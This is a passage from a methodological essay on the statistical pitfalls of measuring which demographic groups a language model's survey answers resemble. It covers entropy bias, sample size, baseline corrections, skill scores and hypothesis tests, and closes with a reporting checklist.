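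Results also depend on whether the survey offers a neutral answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, for every pair of 11 countries. An earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues had forced the model to choose and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. The forced choice may still pick up a slight leaning, as it can with people, but the ranking is weak evidence of how strong that leaning is.

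Choosing the best of several prompts can also change which group wins. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether models could imitate a group by describing it in three different prompts and, for each question, keeping the prompt whose answer came closest to the group's. Suppose Group A scores 0.80 with every prompt, while Group B's three scores on each question are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, with a different prompt doing best each time. Group B averages 0.75 with each prompt, so Group A wins with any single prompt. Keeping the best prompt for each question raises Group B to 0.90 and leaves Group A at 0.80, so Group B wins.

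Taking the best score across prompts raises the result even if the scores differ only by chance. If three scores vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best will be about 0.04 above that average. Santurkar and colleagues found modest improvements for most models when they compared these best scores with scores from a single prompt that described no group. Some of that improvement could come from the selection alone. A fairer test would use one set of questions to choose the prompt and another to measure the score.

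### How many respondents does a group need?

Small samples make opinions look more concentrated than they are. Suppose a large group is evenly split between two answers, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. If a pollster interviews only two members, half the time they will give the same answer and the measured entropy will be zero. The average measured entropy over many such samples is 0.35 nats.

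For larger samples, the entropy is too low by about

(k − 1) / (2n)

nats, where k is the number of options and n the number of respondents. With ten options, this is 0.30 for 15 respondents and 0.013 for 350. In normalized entropy, the error is about 0.13 for the smaller sample and 0.006 for the larger one. The average normalized entropies of all 50 US states in the census study fell between roughly 0.5 and 0.6, so an error of 0.13 is larger than the whole range. The formula is only approximate when some options have few or no answers, as would be common with 15 respondents.

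KL divergence from group to uniform equals ln k minus the group's entropy, so it increases by the same amount. Other distances from a uniform answer also tend to increase, because chance makes a small group's shares less even. A near-uniform model therefore seems further from small groups than it is.

If a model always gives the same answer, its Wasserstein and total variation distances from a group are simple averages over that group's respondents. A small sample makes these averages less certain but doesn't systematically raise or lower them.

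Some religious groups in OpinionQA may show this effect. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population would have only about 25 members in the smaller Pew polls. In the original results, ada scored 0.783 for Buddhists and 0.789 for Hindus, well below its 0.820 for Protestants. For the much sharper text-davinci-003, Buddhists (0.709) and Hindus (0.706) scored higher than Protestants (0.694). Small samples could have lowered the Buddhist and Hindu scores for ada but not for text-davinci-003. But a real difference in opinions could produce the same reversal, because text-davinci-003 also leans toward educated and liberal groups. Researchers could test the small-sample explanation by repeatedly drawing samples of 25 Protestants and checking how far their score falls.

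Czolgowski and Iyasele required at least 10 respondents per persona, which excluded 9 of their 72 combinations of country, sex, age and education. They resampled the respondents to estimate the uncertainty in each distance. The 95 percent intervals were about 0.30 wide for the smallest personas and less than 0.05 wide for those with more than 300 respondents. For comparison, Bielik's average distances from the three countries differed by at most 0.115. Czolgowski and Iyasele chose the worst-matched personas by the lower end of the interval rather than the distance itself, so that a small group would not qualify by chance alone. Resampling measures the uncertainty in a distance but doesn't remove the entropy error, because every new sample is drawn from answers that are already too concentrated.

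The same error affects models when researchers use repeated sampling. If a model's answers are spread across ten options, an entropy estimate from twenty replies would be about 0.2 nats too low, so researchers need enough answers from both the model and the demographic group.

### When is the gap too small to name a winner?

Groups' scores often differ by only a few thousandths, in which case a minor change to the prompt can change the winner. Santurkar and colleagues reported that shuffling the answer options left the overall trends unchanged, but the effect on the closest group varies by model. For ada, the closest group stays the same or ties for first on all 11 traits for which they published shuffled scores. For text-davinci-003, only the closest age group changes, while for text-davinci-002, the closest group changes on five traits.

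| Trait | Closest group, usual order | Closest group, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men (0.763) | Women (0.709) |
| Race | White (0.762) | Asian (0.723) |
| Citizenship | Citizens (0.762) | Non-citizens (0.723) |
| Religious attendance | Never (0.768) | A few times a year (0.716) |
| Political party | Other (0.765) | Democrat (0.726) |

Hindus move even further, from the lowest score of the 12 religious groups with the usual order (0.728) to a tie with agnostics for the highest after shuffling (0.722). Their score hardly changes, but most other groups' scores fall much more. The results for income and ideology are more stable, with the richest bracket and liberals closest in both cases.

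Like shuffling, adding an instruction can change which group is closest. On the 500 most contentious questions, OpenAI's base model davinci was closest to people aged 18 to 29. When the researchers added an instruction to read the question carefully and select one option, davinci was closest to people aged 30 to 49, with a score of 0.841 compared with 0.839 for the next group.

*Randomness, Not Representation* compares the effects of changing the question format with the differences between countries. Khan and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 rating-scale questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, changed whether the model had to reply with a number or the text of the answer. With answers scaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of a step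 on a four-point scale. The format changes often had a larger effect than this difference between countries.

The comparison may understate the problem, because the study's formula multiplies each format's average by its share of the replies before subtracting. With equal numbers of replies in the two formats, this gives half the difference between the averages, so an effect of 0.114 would mean that the averages differ by 0.228. A difference that large makes a ranking based on a single format weak evidence, although it doesn't always change which country is closest.

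The choice of topics also affects which countries seem to belong together. Khan and colleagues sorted 65 countries into clusters with similar scores on the six dimensions of the Values Survey Module, then repeated the sorting with every possible subset of the dimensions. With one or a few dimensions, the clusters matched those from all six little better than chance. With more dimensions, the agreement rose above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This is partly inevitable because the larger subsets contain most of the same data.

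This happened with the human scores as well as the models', so it isn't only a weakness of language models. Countries that are similar in individualism may differ in how they view authority or the long term. In the human data, including the dimension for indulgence and restraint made the clusters most like those from the full set of dimensions, while including masculinity and femininity made them least like those clusters. For the models, including uncertainty avoidance made the clusters most similar to the full-set clusters, and including long-term orientation made them least similar. The models' clusters are harder to interpret, though, because each of the five models answered for a different 13 countries. Two countries could be in the same cluster because the same model answered for both.

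Even the closest country can be a poor match. When the researchers told the models to answer as people from particular countries, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Prompts optimized on half of the questions reduced this to 1.94 times. For most countries, another country's answers would therefore have been a better substitute than the model's.

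## Can a score be corrected for entropy?

An exactly uniform model is a good test of any correction, because it contains no information about any group. If one group still scores as closest after the correction, the correction has failed. The correction also has to give sensible results for a model that matches one group exactly and for a model that puts all its weight on one option, as many post-trained models do.

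### What does subtracting a uniform baseline fix?

The simplest correction measures how much closer the model is to a group than a uniform answer would be:

improvement = uniform answer's distance to the group − model's distance to the group

For a uniform model, the two distances are equal. Every group gets 0 under every measure, so none comes out ahead.

Subtraction also helps with models that contain a little information. The model in the earlier mixture example combines Group A's answers (70, 20, 7 and 3 percent) with a uniform distribution, and uses nothing from Group B's answers (30, 30, 20 and 20 percent). The table shows total variation distances when Group A's answers have a weight of 0.3, with the winning group in bold.

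| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform answer's distance | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Model's distance | 0.315 | **0.085** |
| Improvement over uniform | **0.135** | 0.015 |

Raw distance makes the model seem to represent Group B, but the score improves more for Group A, the only group whose answers are in the model. Group B's score also improves slightly because both groups favor the first option.

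Subtraction works less well when two groups lean the same way. Suppose a model's shares are 35, 25, 25 and 15 percent. One group has the same shares, and a more extreme group has 45, 25, 25 and 5 percent.

| Measure | Improvement, identical group | Improvement, more extreme group |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | **0.102** | 0.098 |
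| KL divergence, group to model | 0.041 | **0.126** |

When distance is measured by total variation, a group identical to the model ties with a group that differs from it on 10 percent of answers. By the triangle inequality, a group's distance from uniform is at most its distance from the model plus the model's distance from uniform. The improvement therefore can't exceed the model's distance from uniform, which is 0.10 here. The identical group reaches that limit, and so does any group further from uniform in the same direction.

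KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, and subtraction makes it favor the wrong group. With k options, the improvement simplifies to

KL improvement = sum over options of group share × ln(k × model share)

This score rises whenever someone in the group switches to an option that the model favors more. A group in which everyone chose the first option would get the highest possible score, 0.34, although the model gives that option only 35 percent.

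Even total variation can score the extreme group higher if the other group's match is slightly imperfect. A group with shares of 33, 25, 25 and 17 percent is only 0.02 from the model, but it is only 0.08 from uniform, so its improvement is 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the extreme group. Subtraction thus shifts the advantage from evenly spread groups to groups that share the model's leanings but hold them more strongly.

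Subtracting the uniform baseline also fails for sharp models, which put nearly all their probability on one option. If a model puts all its probability on one of four options, chosen at random for each question, its total variation distance averages 0.75 for every group, so the uncorrected score favors none of them. But if two groups are 0.20 and 0.40 from uniform, their improvements over the baseline are −0.55 and −0.35, and the group with less even answers appears to match better. This happens because the subtraction corrects for an advantage that the more even group never had with this model.

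A better baseline would be as concentrated as the model but favor options at random. For each question, researchers could reassign the model's shares to the options in every possible order, average the resulting distances to the group, and subtract the model's actual distance. A uniform model would then score 0 for every group, and a model that picked single options at random would score 0 on average. In the mixture example, Group A would still have the higher score, 0.14 to 0.07. But the group identical to the model would still tie with the more extreme one, at 0.15 each, so researchers would still need the raw distance to tell them apart.

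### Does dividing by the baseline work better?

The benchmark SIMBENCH uses division instead of subtraction. In its basic form, the score that Hu and colleagues gave it is

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance to the group / uniform answer's distance to the group)

with total variation as the distance. Forecasters call this kind of ratio a skill score. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it as the gain in accuracy as a proportion of the total gain available.

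A uniform model scores 0 on every question. Division also breaks the tie between the identical group, which now scores 100, and the more extreme group, which scores 50. In the mixture example, Group A scores 30 and Group B scores 15.

The score can become extreme when a group is itself close to uniform, because it then divides by a number near zero. Take a group with shares of 26, 25, 25 and 24 percent, which is 0.01 from uniform. The model with shares of 35, 25, 25 and 15 percent is 0.09 away from this group and scores −800. If the same model scored +50 on nine other questions, its average over all ten would be −35. Chance alone can determine such a score, since a sample of 100 people from a perfectly even population would be about 0.07 from uniform on average.

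If a group's answers are exactly uniform, the score is undefined. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced each question's own baseline with the average baseline of the whole dataset:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance to the group / average uniform distance in the dataset)

This score is stable, and a uniform model still averages 0 over the dataset, but the original problem returns for individual groups. If one group is 0.20 from uniform and another is 0.40, the average is 0.30, and a uniform model scores +33 for the first group and −33 for the second. Dividing every distance in the dataset by the same number doesn't change their order, so this score ranks groups exactly as raw total variation does.

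That matters when researchers compare groups, but not when they compare models on the same questions, which is the benchmark's main purpose. Hu and colleagues also measured how much five leading models' scores changed when the prompt described a specific group instead of the general population. Scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for gender. The researchers concluded that specific groups, especially religious ones, are harder for models to simulate.

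A model that ignored the descriptions would show a similar drop. If half of a population belongs to a group that says yes 80 percent of the time and half to a group that says yes 20 percent of the time, a model that always answers 50–50 matches the population perfectly but is 0.30 from each group. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't be closer to the groups, on average, than to the population they make up, and the difference tends to grow as the groups' views move apart. If religious practice divides people's answers more than gender does, this arithmetic alone would produce a larger drop for religious practice, provided the scores share a baseline. Hu and colleagues, who chose questions on which groups differed most, partly allow for this by describing the drop as a likely upper bound.

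Weather forecasters ran into a related problem two decades ago. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two islands where real forecasting is impossible, so forecasters can only draw temperatures at random from each island's usual range. These forecasts should have zero skill. But when Hamill and Juras pooled the islands and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed a fixed threshold, three standard measures gave positive skill scores, which rose as the two climates diverged. The forecasts appeared skillful only because they reflected the difference between the islands' climates, which the pooled reference left out.

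The effect was also large in real data. One score for winter rain forecasts in the United States was about 0.42 when Hamill and Juras pooled all locations, and 0.28 when they first separated places by how often it rains. Pooling inflated the total forecast score, whereas the SIMBENCH total is right for a uniform model and the error appears only between groups. Both errors come from using one reference for cases that need different ones.

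Their remedy was to calculate skill separately for each climate. For demographic groups, that would be

group score = 100 × (1 − average model distance for the group / average uniform distance for the group)

Averaging over the questions before dividing prevents one near-even question from dominating the score, and a uniform model gets 0 for every group. Sharp models are still a problem. The model that picks options at random would score −275 for the group at 0.20 and −88 for the group at 0.40, so the less even group would again appear to be the better match.

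Whether a uniform baseline is suitable therefore depends on the model's entropy, which a single distance doesn't show. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) reports the gap in normalized entropy between people and model as a separate measure. It also compares how often two members of the same group would give different answers. Neither measure can identify the closest group, because a model that reversed everyone's opinions would have a gap of zero on both. The entropy gap is also an absolute difference, so readers need both entropies to know whether the model's answers are too evenly spread or too concentrated.

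### Can researchers compare groups with similar entropy?

Comparing two groups that are equally far from uniform avoids the need for a correction formula, because a uniform model is equally close to both. For example, a group with shares of 40, 35, 15 and 10 percent and another with the same shares in reverse order are equally far from uniform under every measure in this comparison. If a near-uniform model is closer to one of them, the difference must come from how the model's answers depart from uniform.

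Researchers should match groups on their distance from uniform, using the same measure as the score, because groups with the same entropy can differ in that distance. The polarized group (45, 5, 5 and 45 percent) has the same entropy as a group with 45, 45, 5 and 5 percent but is only half as far from uniform by Wasserstein distance, so a uniform model would still seem to match the polarized group better. If the model is exactly uniform, only the groups' average distances over the survey need to match.

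In many comparisons, no two groups have similar entropy. If answers become steadily less even as income rises, for example, no two income brackets match, and income is one of the traits researchers most want to study. Researchers can instead fit a line that predicts each group's distance to the model from its distance to the uniform distribution, then rank groups by how far they fall from the line.

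For a uniform model, all groups lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1, so no differences remain to rank them by. Subtracting the baseline is the same as fixing the slope at 1 in advance, whereas a fitted line can adapt to a sharp model. For the model that picks single options at random, total variation distance is unrelated to how even a group's answers are, so the slope would be close to 0 and the fit would make almost no correction.

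Entropy would be a worse predictor because it can rank groups differently from total variation distance, as it does for the earlier groups at 50, 25, 25 and 0 percent and at 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent. With a line based on entropy, that mismatch would make even a uniform model appear to favor the first group.

A fitted line can also remove a real influence. Suppose five income brackets, from poorest to richest, have these distances:

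| | Poorest | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to uniform | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Distance to the model | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Improvement over uniform | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Distance from the fitted line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model has moved much closer to the poorest bracket than to the richest, as it might if poorer people had written more of its training text. But the five points lie on a perfect line with a slope of 2, so evenness accounts for the whole pattern in the regression. With only five brackets, regression can't separate the two explanations.

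The same technique can control for sample size. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) examines whether models make larger errors for some societies than others. Smaller samples have noisier averages, and the noise is related to a society's level of development. The study therefore controls for each society's sampling noise when it correlates model error with development.

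### How much of the difference is chance?

Even a perfect model would not have a distance of zero, because a survey reaches only some members of each group. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) estimates how close a model could reasonably get by repeatedly drawing samples from the human respondents and measuring the Wasserstein distance between each sample and the original group. Averaged over 22 groups, this noise floor was 0.031 on OpinionQA, while a uniform distribution over the answer options had a distance of 0.178. On questions from the General Social Survey, the two figures were 0.033 and 0.208.

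The two reference points make a model's distance easier to interpret. The last column of the next table rescales distance for Llama 3 70B on OpinionQA so that the uniform distribution scores 0 and the noise floor scores 100.

| How the model received the group | Distance | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| As the answer to a survey question | 0.138 | 27 |
| As a first-person biography | 0.143 | 24 |
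| As an instruction to play a group member | 0.209 | −21 |
| After training on other Pew surveys | 0.094 | 57 |

The same untrained model scores better or worse than a uniform answer depending on the prompt's wording. Even after training, a little under half of the possible improvement remains unachieved, which is far more than respondent sampling can explain.

These reference points are averages, so ranking individual groups requires a separate noise floor and uniform baseline for each. A uniform model would score above 0 for groups whose answers are evenly spread and below 0 for the others, just as it does on SIMBENCH. The noise floor also varies with sample size. If a large group is split 50–50 on a yes-or-no question, two samples of 25 members will differ by about 0.11 on average, and two samples of 1,000 by about 0.02.

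The model's answers can be noisy too. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) ran every simulated respondent twice to measure how much the model's answers varied between runs. It simulated only about 100 respondents per question but calculated the human answer distributions from the full surveys.

Hypothesis tests are another way to account for chance. Hong and colleagues proposed them partly because no particular distance marks a good match. In their permutation test, they pool the human and model answers, then repeatedly relabel them at random as human or model and recalculate the difference between the two groups. If few of the relabeled datasets show a difference as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation for the original difference.

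Choosing a group with such tests can go wrong when the model is uniform, meaning it gives every answer the same probability. Under the second test, which uses the largest gap between cumulative shares, the uniform model's gap is 0.45 from Group A and 0.10 from Group B. At the 5 percent threshold, researchers would need about 19 answers each from the model and the group to reject a match with Group A, but about 369 each to reject a match with Group B. With 100 answers from each, they would reject Group A but not Group B. If they treated the failure to reject as evidence of a match, they would conclude that a model with no information can represent Group B.

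Group size can have the same effect. Suppose two groups each differ from the model by 0.20, and the researchers have 100 model answers. For a group of 25 respondents, the gap must exceed 0.30 to be significant, so the test finds no significant difference. For a group of 1,000, the threshold is 0.14, so the test rejects the match. Researchers can't fairly rank groups by the proportion of rejected questions unless they have equal numbers of respondents from each group.

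The tests are better at refuting a claim that a model can stand in for a group. The threshold allows 5 percent false alarms, so even a perfect model would fail about 25 of the 498 questions that Hong and colleagues used. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed at least three quarters of the 498, which chance can't explain. To decide between two groups, researchers would do better to resample the questions and respondents and check how often the same group is the closer match.

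### Does the model reproduce the differences between groups?

A model can have a small average error while giving everyone the same answer, so *Population Fidelity*, the September 2026 framework from da Silva and colleagues, also scores two other requirements.

Accuracy is 1 minus the average scaled Wasserstein distance between each group's real and simulated answers. Adaptability compares the typical distance between two groups in the model with that in the survey. It is 0.5 if the model's groups are either half or twice as far apart as the real ones. Structure is the rank correlation between the between-group distances in the model and those in the survey, so it is high when the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model. A negative correlation counts as 0.

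da Silva and colleagues illustrate the components with three equally large groups whose average opinions are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. One model gives every group the answers of the whole population. Another exaggerates the differences, with averages of 3.34, 5 and 6.66. A third swaps the answers of the middle group and the highest group. The last row adds a case that is not in their illustration, in which the lowest and highest groups trade places.

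| Model | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated differences | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Middle and highest swapped | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest and highest swapped | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

All four models reproduce the overall population exactly and have nearly the same accuracy. Because the total is a geometric mean, it is 0 if any component is 0. A uniform model would get 0 for the same reason as the model that gives everyone the same answer.

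In the added row, the lowest and highest groups trade places, which completely reverses the order of the groups but leaves the distances between them unchanged. Adaptability and structure are therefore perfect, and accuracy falls by just 0.06. The total is higher than for the model that exaggerates real differences, so researchers also need to check which group is higher and which is lower.

The published results leave little doubt that real models lack structure. Structure was the lowest component in 159 of the 164 combinations tested, with a median of 0.06, compared with 0.83 for accuracy. Giving every group the average survey answer would have scored between 0.85 and 0.92 on accuracy, depending on the question. Making the models' groups differ more would not be enough to fix the lack of structure. Models without extra training exaggerated the differences between groups in nine combinations,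 but structure exceeded 0.1 in only one of them.

Part of the shortfall could come from sampling noise in the survey, whose 687 groups average about 39 respondents each. Two groups of that size with identical, evenly divided views on a yes-or-no question would differ by about 0.09 by chance, so even a perfect model could not reach a structure of 1. The 2026 study of everyday norms removed this kind of noise by splitting each society's respondents into two halves and averaging their answers separately. Chance errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so the covariance between the halves reflects only real differences between societies. Without that correction, noise would make the human differences look too large and the models' differences too small in comparison.

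*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) estimated such a ceiling and also checked the direction of the differences. Robbani gave the open model Mistral-7B descriptions of 169 combined identities, such as Asian and Hindu, and compared its answers with Pew surveys. For each question, Robbani ranked the groups by their opinions and correlated the model's ranking with the survey ranking. A reversed order would give a negative correlation. The average correlation was between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on the traits, while sampling noise would have limited it to between 0.81 and 0.86.

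A baseline that ignored the group did better than the model. For combinations of age and party, predicting the average of the other groups' real answers to the same question gave an error of 0.133, compared with 0.300 for Mistral-7B. The model did contain some information about the groups, since Robbani found that the distances between its internal representations of them correlated with the distances in the survey, at up to about 0.63. But very little of this information affected its answers. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the predictions by less than 2 percent of their total error.

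*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) also correlated the differences between groups in human answers with the differences between the same groups in simulated answers. It found that the simulated answers were often similar for groups whose human answers were very different.

### Do opinions fit together in the same way?

*Beyond Marginal Distributions*, from January 2026, tests whether simulated groups reproduce the relationships between answers to different questions. For example, if the human groups that value family most also value respect for authority most, the simulated groups should do the same. The researchers averaged each group's answers to every ordinal question, correlated every pair of questions across ten groups, and compared the human and simulated correlation tables. Libovický's earlier self-correlation distance applied a similar idea to individual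 respondents.

One study tested two ways of making the small model Phi-3 answer as a group. The first put a persona in the prompt. The second used OpinionGPT, which has versions of the model trained on Reddit posts from particular groups. OpinionGPT matched the answer distributions better for eight of the ten groups, but personas reproduced the pattern of correlations better.

| | Match between individual questions | Match between broad topics |
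|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Personas | **0.16** | **0.24** |
| Human averages shuffled between groups | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both methods are far below the human ceiling, and the advantage of personas depends on how the researchers compare the tables. For individual questions, OpinionGPT's correlations were slightly closer in size to the human ones, with a typical error of 0.64 against 0.68 for personas, even though OpinionGPT matched the human pattern less well.

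A uniform model can't gain from this method because it gives every group the same average, which leaves nothing to correlate. Small random differences between samples would produce a match close to 0. But the method ignores entropy because it uses only average answers, so a polarized group can look identical to one that always chooses the middle. Personas had the better correlation pattern even though they often collapsed onto one answer and greatly understated disagreement within groups.

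These methods and *Population Fidelity* require a separate set of answers for each group. They can show whether a model changes its answers correctly when asked to answer as a Democrat or a German. An unprompted model gives only one distribution per question, so there are no differences between groups to assess. A model could imitate every group well and still resemble one of them by default. Researchers have to study that default with distances, baselines and matched groups.

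### What should researchers report?

Hamill and Juras advise forecasters to check, before using a measure, that it gives a forecast without skill a score of zero. For group matching, researchers can run a uniform answer through their entire procedure and see whether any group comes out as the best match.

| What to report | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Each group's own distance from uniform, under the same measure as the score | With one shared baseline, a uniform model scored +33 for one group and −33 for another |
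| Raw distance as well as improvement over uniform | A perfect match tied with a more extreme group, and lost to it under KL divergence |
| The model's normalized entropy, next to the group's | A uniform baseline made less even groups win when a model picked single options at random |
| The closest group under a second measure and with the options reordered | Qwen was closest to China by one measure and Germany by another, and reordering changed the closest group on five traits for text-davinci-002 |
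| The number of respondents and the noise floor for each group | The same gap of 0.20 was significant for 1,000 respondents but not for 25 |
| For models prompted as groups, the error of a single answer for everyone | The average survey answer was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of 164 combinations |
| For models prompted as groups, which group is higher on each question | A model that reversed the order of three groups received a total of 0.95 |
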